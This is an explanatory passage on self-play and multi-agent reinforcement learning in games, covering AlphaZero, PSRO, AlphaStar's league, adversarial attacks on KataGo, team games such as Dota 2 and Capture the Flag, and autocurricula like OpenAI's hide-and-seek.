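AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games. In a 100-game match, the trained program won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat the shogi champion Elmo by 90 games to eight with two draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 to 40. AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues likened its search to the selective kind that Shannon had originally preferred. McCarthy had regretted the lack of selective search in Deep Blue, and it returned, as he had hoped, through work on Go, another zero-sum game.

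### Why self-play needs no human data

The minimax theorem partly explains how AlphaZero succeeded without training on human games. If a program can find an equilibrium strategy by playing itself, that strategy's worst-case guarantee also holds against people, so the designer needs no data on how people play.

This doesn't carry over to games where players need a shared convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Researchers later saw self-play agents fail in this way when paired with humans.

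Even in a two-player zero-sum game, the guarantee applies only to the equilibrium strategy, which self-play may not find. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. A program that favours rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, and then with rock again. The program seems to be improving because each version beats the previous one every time, but an opponent who knows the current version can also beat it every time.

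### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play, Brown's method from 1949, avoids the problem by replying to the average of all earlier versions instead of the latest one. The table shows six versions under each method, starting with rock. When two replies to the average are equally good, the program switches to the new one. The last column gives the exploitability of the average strategy, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1.

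| Version | Reply to the latest version | Reply to the average | Average so far (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | Paper | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 | Rock | Scissors | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 5 | Paper | Scissors | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 1/5 |
| 6 | Scissors | Scissors | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6 |

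In the second column, every version has an exploitability of 1, however long the training lasts. Averaging those versions would give the equilibrium here only because each move appears equally often, and it would fail if a win with rock counted double. Fictitious play approaches the equilibrium in either case, but slowly, and it gives weak early versions as much weight as strong recent ones.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced a more general procedure, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It keeps a growing collection of policies and assigns each a weight.

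1. Start with one policy for each player, such as random play.
2. Simulate games between the policies and enter the average payoffs in a table.
3. Solve the table as a small game, for instance by finding a Nash equilibrium, which gives a mixture of policies for each player.
4. Hold the opponents' mixture fixed and train a new policy to beat it.
5. Add the new policy to the collection and return to step 2.

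The fourth step is a single-agent problem, because an opponent that has stopped learning is part of the environment, so any reinforcement learning method can find the reply. In rock-paper-scissors, if the collection starts with only rock, the first reply added is paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next reply is scissors. Once all three moves are in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no reply can beat that on average.

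PSRO amounts to replying only to the latest policy when all the weight is on the newest entry, and to fictitious play when the weights are equal. Filling in the payoff table is the computationally demanding part. Two players with 100 policies each have 10,000 pairings to simulate, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of players.

The third step is where PSRO depends on the type of game. In a two-player zero-sum game, it doesn't matter much which equilibrium of the table the program finds, but in a game like the friends' choice of restaurant, the equilibrium it finds determines what the next policy learns to reply to.

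### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Its units counter one another much as rock, paper and scissors do, and a player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step. In late 2018 an early version of DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professional player Grzegorz Komincz five games to none, although it could see more of the map at once than a human can. It lost a rematch after DeepMind restricted its view.

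Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described the final version of AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It first learned to imitate recorded human games, which alone placed it above 84 per cent of human players. It then trained in a league with three kinds of agent.

- **Main agents** play against copies of themselves and against past members of the league. They meet an opponent more often if they tend to lose to it, so one that wins 60 per cent of the time comes up three times as often as one that wins 20 per cent. These are the agents that DeepMind finally tested.
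- **Main exploiters** play only against the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them. They don't need to do well against anybody else.
- **League exploiters** play against all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

Main exploiters and league exploiters both periodically returned to the imitation-trained starting point to find new lines of attack. DeepMind compared them to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws. The league had three main agents, one for each of the game's races, along with three main exploiters and six league exploiters. Over 44 days it produced almost 900 distinct players.

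Smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, measured what each part contributed. Plain self-play produced agents with an Elo rating, a score calculated from match results, of 1,519. Adding games against past versions raised the rating only to 1,540. But against the past version that was hardest for them to beat, the plain self-play agents won only 46 per cent of games, while agents trained on the mixture won about 70 per cent. Most of the forgetting therefore did not show up in the rating. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

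The experiments also showed a practical limit to the argument that self-play needs no human data. An agent trained without human data was rated 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. A learner that starts with random actions has almost no chance of finding the thousands of steps that a workable strategy requires.

AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races. It was rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, though this does not make it a world champion. Vinyals and colleagues noted that the anonymous games did not test whether an opponent could learn to exploit it by playing it repeatedly.

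"Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning" introduced StarCraft as a stepping stone to real-world problems in which agents must "compete and coordinate". It ended by naming personal assistants and self-driving cars as problems that also involve real-time decisions, a vast range of actions and hidden information. One-on-one StarCraft tests competition under these conditions, but it gives no evidence on coordination, which matters more than competition in driving. This is a small example of the habit that Dafoe and colleagues criticised, of treating success against opponents as progress on dealing with other agents in general.

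### Amateur-level play that beats superhuman Go programs

KataGo, a public Go program trained by a method much like AlphaZero's, plays far above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat it. These programs played against a fixed copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. It arranged the board so that KataGo passed too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the adversary then lost 1,000 games out of 1,000.

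Wang and colleagues repeated the attack against the repaired program, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent until just before it loses the ring. The next table gives the adversary's results as KataGo examines more positions before each move.

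| KataGo version | Positions examined per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Repaired | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, so searching more helps but isn't a practical defence.

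The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary loses to human amateurs. This is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to fade among highly skilled players.

The weakness also appears in other superhuman programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, learned the technique from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

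An equilibrium strategy wins at least half its games if it plays each colour equally often. If a win counts as 1, KataGo's 2.7 per cent win rate at 4,096 positions implies an exploitability of at least 0.47, where 0.5 is the worst possible. The poker program Polaris had also beaten professionals while remaining highly exploitable, but this was discovered only through an exact calculation that is impossible for Go.

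KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack and won 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000. The defence had increased the computation needed for the attack without removing the weakness. Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical.

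Tesauro's 1995 warning fits this case well. A program that plays only itself learns about the positions its own play produces, and strong players rarely build such rings. AlphaStar's exploiters address the same gap by deliberately searching for losing positions.

### Stratego and Generals.io

Recent work has made self-play cheaper and extended it to games with far more hidden information than poker. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways. An earlier industrial project had spent millions of dollars on the game without surpassing the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained for a few thousand dollars. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, four draws and one loss.

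Ataraxos handles cycling in its learning rule, without a league. A regularisation penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the options that currently look best. The penalty and the updates both start large and shrink during training, and keeping them in proportion damps the swings from one strategy to another. A second network learns to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program uses those predictions to look ahead during a game.

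The match tested exploitability somewhat better than AlphaStar's anonymous games did, because Niemeijer had three weeks to prepare between games and knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. But one expert playing 20 games is a much weaker test than an adversary trained to exploit the program. KataGo, for example, was in public use for years without anybody finding the ring attack.

Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set a new record in Hanabi, a fully cooperative card game. Methods that researchers developed largely on competitive games can therefore work in a cooperative one, at least when the partners come from the same program.

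Plain self-play also remains useful. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to an online strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, their agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The humans still won about a quarter and a third of their games, respectively, and neither score sets an upper limit on how often an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent could win.

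## Team against team: RoboCup, Capture the Flag and Dota 2

In soccer, Capture the Flag and the video game Dota 2, a program has teammates, unlike in one-on-one StarCraft, although one side still wins and the other loses. If programs learn to cooperate in such games, then AI research on zero-sum games covered more cooperation than the term "zero-sum" suggests. How much more depends on what teammates must do for each other that a single player controlling the whole team would not have to do.

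### Common interest inside a zero-sum game

Lee and Hung (2026), in *DelAC*, define a game with common payoffs within teams as one where any two members of a team get the same payoff at every combination of actions. A two-team zero-sum game adds the condition that one team's gain is the other's loss. If $\mathbf{a}$ is the combination of everybody's actions and the teams are $A$ and $B$, then

$$u_i(\mathbf{a}) = v(\mathbf{a}) \ \text{ for every } i \text{ in } A, \qquad u_j(\mathbf{a}) = -v(\mathbf{a}) \ \text{ for every } j \text{ in } B.$$

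If team $B$'s behaviour is fixed, the members of $A$ play a common-interest game. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a later benchmark, works this way because the opponent is the game's built-in program. If one person controls all of $A$ and another controls all of $B$, they play an ordinary two-player zero-sum game.

Real teammates act separately, and this can greatly reduce their winnings. Suppose Ann and Bob play against Carol, and all three show a coin at the same moment. The team wins 1 from Carol if all three coins match, and nothing otherwise. If Ann shows heads with probability $p$ and Bob with probability $q$, their expected winnings are $pq$ when Carol shows heads and $(1-p)(1-q)$ when she shows tails. The product of these amounts is at most $\tfrac1{16}$, so the smaller is at most $\tfrac14$. Ann and Bob can guarantee $\tfrac14$ by each tossing a fair coin. A single player holding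 both coins would show two heads or two tails with equal probability and win half the time. Ann and Bob do worse because their separate tosses fail to match each other half the time.

In *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, von Stengel and Koller (1997) studied teams in this position. The team-maxmin solution is the set of independent strategies, one per member, with the best guarantee for the team:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_n}\ \min_{y}\ v(x_1,\dots,x_n,y).$$

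*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (2016) notes that such a solution always exists, and Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, extends the result to a wider class of infinite games. No Nash equilibrium can give the team more, because in equilibrium the opponent is already choosing the reply that hurts the team most, but an equilibrium can give it less. For example, if Ann and Bob always show heads and Carol always shows tails, the team wins nothing, and neither Ann nor Bob can do better by switching alone.

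The minimax theorem fails here too. If Carol has to announce her mixed strategy first, her best choice is a fair coin, and Ann and Bob can reply with two heads and win half the time. Moving first therefore lowers the team's average score by a quarter of a point, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game it would make no difference. The gap also grows with the size of the team. Five teammates who must all match Carol can guarantee only a $\tfrac1{32}$ chance of winning by acting independently, while a single player with five coins can still guarantee $\tfrac12$.

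Ann and Bob could fix the problem by secretly tossing one coin before the game and both copying it. That would not be enough if they learned different things during play. Suppose Ann can peek at Carol's coin but can't tell Bob what she saw. Ann will always match Carol, but Bob still has to guess.

| What the teammates can share | Nobody sees Carol's coin | Ann sees Carol's coin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing random or private | 1/4 | 1/2 |
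| A secret coin toss before play | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Private messages during play | 1/2 | 1 |

The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) rank the three arrangements in the same order in general, and in the reverse order for computational difficulty. Finding the team's best strategy is very hard without any communication and sometimes hard with a plan agreed beforehand. With private communication throughout, it takes polynomial time, because the team can act as one player. A designer can therefore make a team game much easier to solve by letting teammates share what they see.

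### RoboCup

Littman's grid soccer of 1994 had one player on each side. RoboCup, an international robot soccer initiative, has run competitions between full teams since 1997. In the simulated version, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents. It makes a decision ten times a second, with incomplete information and no certainty that its actions will have the intended effect.

In *Layered Learning in Multiagent Systems* (2000), Stone used robot soccer to study whether agents with limited communication could learn both individual skills and how to work together against opponents. He concluded that they could, although the learning was fairly limited in scope. His players learned how and where to pass against particular opponents, without an explicit model of what those opponents would do. Much of the work was deciding which parts of the problem to solve by learning.

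RoboCup is evidence that AI researchers were studying cooperation before they had finished with contests. It began the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and Stone's main question was about working together. But this was cooperation among teammates who already wanted the same result. According to Dafoe and colleagues, Sarit Kraus argued that same year that researchers should also study cooperation between agents with mixed motives.

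Successful teams in the simulation league also relied heavily on their human designers. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) note in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* that the teams using reinforcement learning combined it with hand-engineering, a human breakdown of the task, centralised control and simple non-visual inputs. The researchers wanted agents that learned teamwork without these aids.

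### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind used Capture the Flag, a mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and the capture counts only if its own flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. The agents played on randomly generated maps, saw only their own screen pixels and game points, and could not send each other messages.

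A win or loss at the end of a five-minute Capture the Flag game gives an agent little information about which of its thousands of actions helped, or whether its teammate was responsible. This is the credit assignment problem. DeepMind addressed it by giving each agent its own internal reward and letting those rewards evolve.

1. Thirty agents trained at the same time. For each game, the program drew teammates and opponents of roughly similar skill from this population.
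2. Each agent $p$ converted its game points $\rho_{p,t}$ into an internal reward $\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})$, with adjustable weights on 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning then maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{w}_p(\rho_{p,t})\Big].$$

3. A slower, evolutionary process judged the agents by how often their teams won. It replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones, including altered reward weights.

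An agent could therefore learn from rewards for its own actions, while the evolutionary process selected rewards that helped its team win. Early in training, the agents gave a large weight to picking up the opponents' flag. Later they reduced that weight and doubled both the reward for tagging and the penalty for letting the other side score. Midway through training they often followed a teammate who was carrying the flag, but later they mostly stopped doing this and defended their home base more often. A baseline agent trained only on the win-or-lose signal learned nothing, and one with hand-tuned rewards did not reach the level of strong human players.

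In a tournament on new maps, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of experienced human players. The agents reacted faster at close range and hit 80 per cent of their tagging shots, compared with 48 per cent for people. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to a human level, the agents still won more often than people did. Two professional games testers, who could talk freely, then practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents. The testers won 25 per cent of the games and drew 6.3 per cent.

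The evidence on mixed teams is weaker. In the tournament, people beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a partner, and these mixed teams had a 5 per cent chance of winning. Jaderberg and colleagues took this as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar partners. The result shows that an agent could help an unfamiliar partner, but it could have done so just by shooting well. The mixed teams' losses may have come from the person's weaker play, poor coordination or both.

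### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a structure in each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five trained for ten months by self-play, playing 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones. It supported 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman et al., 2019) describes a team controlled by five copies of a single neural network, one per hero. The copies had identical weights but separate memories, and each received an input indicating which hero it controlled. Dota 2 gives all five members of a team the same view of the map, so the copies' observations were nearly identical. The program also pooled some of their processed information before each decision.

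The program chose its heroes as though each team were a single player. OpenAI estimated the chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams drawn from the 17 heroes, then used minimax search to pick the hero that gave the program the best chance if the opponents made their most damaging choices.

OpenAI Five lost both its games at a major tournament in August 2018, but on 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. It won 99.4 per cent of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.0 per cent excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team faced the same version, and according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, players repeated whatever had worked best. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning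 42 games between them.

These results show that few human teams could find a weakness in four days. A deliberate search may find weaknesses that ordinary opponents miss, as the ring attack on KataGo showed. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) ran such a search on TiZero, a program that plays simulated football. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas, repeatedly altered the starting situation in each, and kept the situations where another policy would have done much better than TiZero. It found varied failures, including mistakes over offside.

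### Team spirit

OpenAI also had to decide how far each hero should learn from its own results and how far from its team's. It gave rewards for intermediate achievements, such as collecting gold or destroying a building, and subtracted the average of the enemy heroes' rewards so that the whole scheme remained zero-sum. Within the team, it used a setting called team spirit, $\tau$. If hero $i$ earns a raw reward $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar{\rho}$, the hero's final reward is

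$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar{\rho}.$$

Suppose one hero collects 500 gold, worth 3 points on OpenAI's scale, because a second hero dies protecting the first and loses 1 point. Nothing happens to the other three, so the team's average is 0.4. The table leaves out the enemy team's average, which OpenAI subtracts from each of the five rewards.

| Hero | Raw reward | τ = 0 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 |
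|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collects the gold | 3 | 3 | 2.22 | 0.4 |
| Dies protecting it | −1 | −1 | −0.58 | 0.4 |
| Each of the others | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Team total | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The sacrifice leaves the team 2 points better off than if nothing had happened. Counting only these events, the hero who dies gains from it only if $\tau$ is above about 0.71. At lower values, the heroes are in a mixed-motive game, and the one who would die has a reason not to make the sacrifice. At $\tau = 1$, the heroes' interests are identical.

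OpenAI cared about the result at $\tau = 1$ but started training at 0.3. With full sharing, a hero's reward also depends on its four teammates' actions, which makes it hard to learn the effects of its own. In small experiments, a setting of 0 worked best at the very beginning of training and 0.5 somewhat later. Berner and colleagues expected 1 to be best in late training but did not test this. A second program, trained from scratch in the final version of the environment, had reached a planned setting of only 0.8 when it was beating OpenAI Five in more than 98 per cent of games. It differed in other ways too, so this doesn't show that 0.8 is better, but full sharing was evidently not necessary for play at that level.

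Raising $\tau$ settles any conflict between teammates by changing their rewards. The heroes never had to persuade one another to share or punish one that didn't. A designer who controls all five players can do this, but two drivers, or two companies with separate programs, have no common designer to do it for them.

### Playing with people

The World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018) reported that an early version of OpenAI Five kept cooperating when a person replaced one of the bots. At the event in April 2019, OpenAI put well-known Dota 2 personalities on teams that each included three bots. One of them, Sheever, said that her bot teammate "gave his life for me at some point" and seemed to trust her to know what she was doing. A public cooperative mode then drew 18,689 players, more than the 15,019 who played competitively.

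This is encouraging but hard to assess. OpenAI published a win rate for the competitive games, but the evidence for the cooperative ones is mostly what players said about them. The result of the exhibition match doesn't help, because both sides mixed humans and bots, so a mixed team was certain to win. A better test would have compared the bots with human teammates of equal skill, or measured how much a person's results improved with bots that had practised with people.

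Sheever's remark also shows how the formal game differs from the one people play. Human teammates may care about their own statistics, or about who gets the blame, so they have reasons to doubt each other. A bot trained with full team spirit has no interests separate from the team's.

### How much cooperation these games contain

Credit assignment is a real problem of cooperation, and both DeepMind and OpenAI had to solve it. Dividing up roles is another. At one stage, OpenAI's heroes all stayed together in one part of the map and gave up the resources elsewhere. The researchers then assigned heroes to areas and penalised them for leaving, although a later experiment suggested that this made little difference. The trained program concentrated resources on its strongest heroes, as human teams do, and sometimes left one or two heroes out of an attack because they were busy elsewhere. Other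 roles came from hand-written rules. In human play, the poorest heroes usually buy the items that benefit the whole team, and OpenAI scripted this job using the program's prediction of which heroes would end up poorest.

Teammates who share one payoff have nothing to bargain over. A promise to cover a teammate needs no enforcement, since breaking it would hurt the player who broke it just as much, and no player has to wonder whether a teammate is lying to gain an advantage. Dafoe and colleagues name understanding others, communication, commitment and institutions as the main capabilities for cooperation, and place problems of trust, deception and commitment in mixed-motive settings. Of these capabilities, team games exercise understanding others and sometimes communication. Opposing teams gain nothing by cooperating, so two-team games combine the zero-sum and common-interest extremes without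 the mixed-motive cases between them. The same is true of later team contests such as OpenAI's hide-and-seek.

Using copies of one policy as teammates also removes the difficulty of sharing conventions, since a convention that one copy learns is known to all of them. When teammates are interchangeable, Lee and Hung's method needs only one policy per team. For two teams of five players with ten actions each, this reduces the number of variables in the equilibrium calculation from 210 to 42. They point out that real teammates can be interchangeable too, since the bots in a network attack are often clones of the same code.

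Identical teammates can still struggle to divide up work. Suppose two robots with nothing to tell them apart must guard different doors. If both follow the same rule and choose independently, they can do no better than pick a door at random, which leaves one unguarded half the time. OpenAI avoided this by telling each copy which hero it was playing. DeepMind's agents had more varied teammates, drawn from a population of 30, but these had all learned the game in the same training run.

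## Whether competition generates ever harder tasks, 1990 to 2026

The most ambitious argument for studying contests rests on the opponent's ability to learn, rather than on convenient mathematics. A learner that has mastered a fixed task gains little from more practice, but an opponent that also learns can make a solved task unsolved again. If this continued indefinitely, a game with a few simple rules would supply an endless series of harder problems without anyone having to design them.

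Early support came from simulated evolution. In 1990 Danny Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. He also evolved the test lists, favouring those that the networks failed to sort, so a network could not survive by handling a fixed set of easy lists. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved the bodies and behaviour of simulated creatures that competed for possession of a cube. Trapit Bansal and colleagues applied the approach to reinforcement learning in 2017, with simulated bodies that learned sumo wrestling and soccer goal shooting by playing against each other.

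### The solitary Go player

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) based a research manifesto on the idea, *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine a person alone at a Go board who places black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board with stones, and a player who has found it has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the puzzle becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

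Leibo and colleagues argued that much AI research at the time was like playing alone. Researchers built a simulated world, trained an agent until it mastered that world, and then had to build another. They called this bottleneck the "problem problem" and proposed to solve it with an autocurriculum, a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt to each other. A challenge is any change that makes a learner's current policy better or worse relative to the alternatives. The learner doesn't need to experiment deliberately, because it faces new situations whenever the others change what they do.

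Besides competition, the manifesto identifies a second source of such challenges, cooperation that keeps breaking down. For example, everyone who uses a fishery gains by catching more, but they all lose if the fish run out. The group can agree to punish overfishing, but punishment takes effort, and each member would prefer the others to do it. The group might then hire watchmen, but someone has to monitor them, so each solution creates another problem of the same kind. Leibo and colleagues cite simulations of the first step, in which agents learned to punish those who took too much, and offer the later steps as a hypothesis.

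The fishery is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly conflict. Games of pure common interest may stop producing challenges, as the solitary puzzle does, because players who have settled on a solution, such as driving on the left, have no reason to change. The manifesto therefore gives researchers a reason to study games with some conflict, but not to prefer zero-sum games.

### Hide-and-seek

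The best-known demonstration came from OpenAI later that year, when Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents could move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

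After the preparation phase, each hider received 1 point per step if every hider was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any hider. Seekers received the opposite. An agent that strayed too far from the play area lost 10 points, but otherwise this was a two-team zero-sum game. Agents received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps. All the agents used copies of one policy and trained by self-play.

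| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the shelters | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
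| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth stage to be the last. Box riding works because of a quirk in the simulation that lets an agent push itself along even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it.

Teammates also learned to divide the work. When defending against box riding, teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

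How far the agents progressed depended partly on the amount of computation. Reaching the fourth stage took 34 hours and 31.7 billion frames of simulated play, and training runs that used a quarter as much data per update never reached it. Training also used a network that could see the whole environment. Without that network, agents trained with the same amount of computation did not get past the third stage.

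Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity, another way for agents to learn without a designed series of tasks. They rewarded agents for reaching situations the agents had rarely seen. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also counted details such as rotation and speed. A designer using curiosity therefore has to decide which kinds of novelty to reward. In hide-and-seek, competition gave agents a reason to move boxes without the designer having to reward that directly.

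The evidence that the agents had learned general skills is much weaker. Baker and colleagues gave hide-and-seek agents further training on five other tasks in the same world and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents pretrained on curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents pretrained on curiosity at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall. They were also slightly slower than agents trained from scratch at learning to build a shelter around an object, although the hiders had spent much of their earlier training building shelters.

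Agents from the sixth stage were 20 per cent better than agents from the first at returning to their starting point. But on the two building tasks, agents from the first stage, which had not yet learned to use tools, did about as well as those from later stages. The first-stage agents were best at remembering the hidden boxes, and agents lost this ability with later training. The series of harder problems clearly made agents better at hide-and-seek, but it improved only some of their other abilities.

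### Where the new problems came from

The six stages in hide-and-seek depended on the setup as well as on competition. When Baker and colleagues removed the randomly placed walls but kept the varied teams, only four stages appeared. With one hider, one seeker and no walls, there were two. Opponents gave the agents a reason to exploit what the researchers had put in the world. Baker and colleagues accepted that the possible strategies were limited and thought that the agents probably would not go beyond the sixth stage. Go has simpler rules and far more room for new strategies. A contest can therefore stay interesting for a very long time, but how long depends on the game as well as the opponents.

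A contest can also become too one-sided for either player to learn anything. If seekers find the hiders every time, the hiders get the same reward whatever they try. Self-play reduces this risk when one policy plays both sides, but not when the learners have different roles or separate policies. Bansal and colleagues found that one wrestler could pull ahead early and leave the other unable to recover, so they trained agents against older versions of their opponents.

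Evenly matched opponents may still cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Leibo and colleagues described this as an autocurriculum that chases its own tail. They suggested that people escape such cycles because human cultures remember what earlier generations learned. Self-play programs can do something similar by keeping old versions of themselves as opponents, as AlphaStar's league did.

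### Separating progress from cycling

In 2019 David Balduzzi and colleagues set out a way to separate the two in a symmetric zero-sum game. Write $A_{ij}$ for the average margin by which strategy $i$ beats strategy $j$, so that $A_{ji} = -A_{ij}$. With $n$ strategies, give each one a score equal to its average margin against all of them, including itself:

$$r_i = \frac1n\sum_{j} A_{ij}.$$

Every margin then splits into two parts:

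$$A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}.$$

The difference in scores is the transitive part, which ranks the strategies from worst to best. The remainder, $C_{ij}$, is the cyclic part. It adds up to zero for each strategy, so no strategy gains from it on average.

Suppose a program has gone through three versions, with these margins for the version named at the start of each row.

| | Against version 1 | Against version 2 | Against version 3 | Average |
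|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Version 2 | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Version 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Each new version beats the one before it by 4 points, but its average score is only 1 point higher. The other 3 points are cyclic, so the winning margin overstates progress. Version 3 is 2 points better than version 1 on average, yet it loses their match by 1 because the cycle gives version 1 a 3-point advantage.

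In a game with no cyclic part, beating the latest version would always mean beating all the earlier ones, so plain self-play would produce steady improvement. There would be no best version to find if the game had no transitive part. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that when a game has a large cyclic part, training should widen a population of strategies instead of looking for a single winner.

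The split depends on which strategies are in the table. A table containing only versions of KataGo would probably not have shown KataGo's weakness to the ring attack. Leibo and colleagues wrote in 2019 that self-play in chess and Go did seem to keep producing new ideas. It did, but the ring attack later showed that a program can keep gaining new ideas and still have a serious weakness.

### Generating environments instead of opponents

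An alternative is to generate the tasks directly. In 2019 Rui Wang and colleagues introduced POET, a program that creates new environments and trains agents to solve them. Their agents walked over obstacle courses, and the program kept altering the courses and discarding any that were too easy or too hard. The difficulty came from the courses rather than from an opponent, so this method can produce harder tasks without a contest between agents.

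Samvelyan's method MAESTRO combines the two approaches by varying the opponent and the environment together in two-player laser tag and car racing. It keeps a separate list of difficult environments for each past opponent and chooses opponent-environment pairs in which the learner's regret is high, meaning the learner appears to have done much worse than it could have. Choosing the hardest opponent and the hardest environment separately can miss the hardest pair, because a narrow track may be difficult against one driver and easy against another. As training went on, the laser tag arenas gained more walls and the racetracks more sharp turns.

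### Language models that play against themselves

Since 2025 several groups have tested the autocurriculum argument on large language models, programs that learn to produce text by predicting the next word. These groups care more about improving the models' reasoning on other subjects than about how well the models play.

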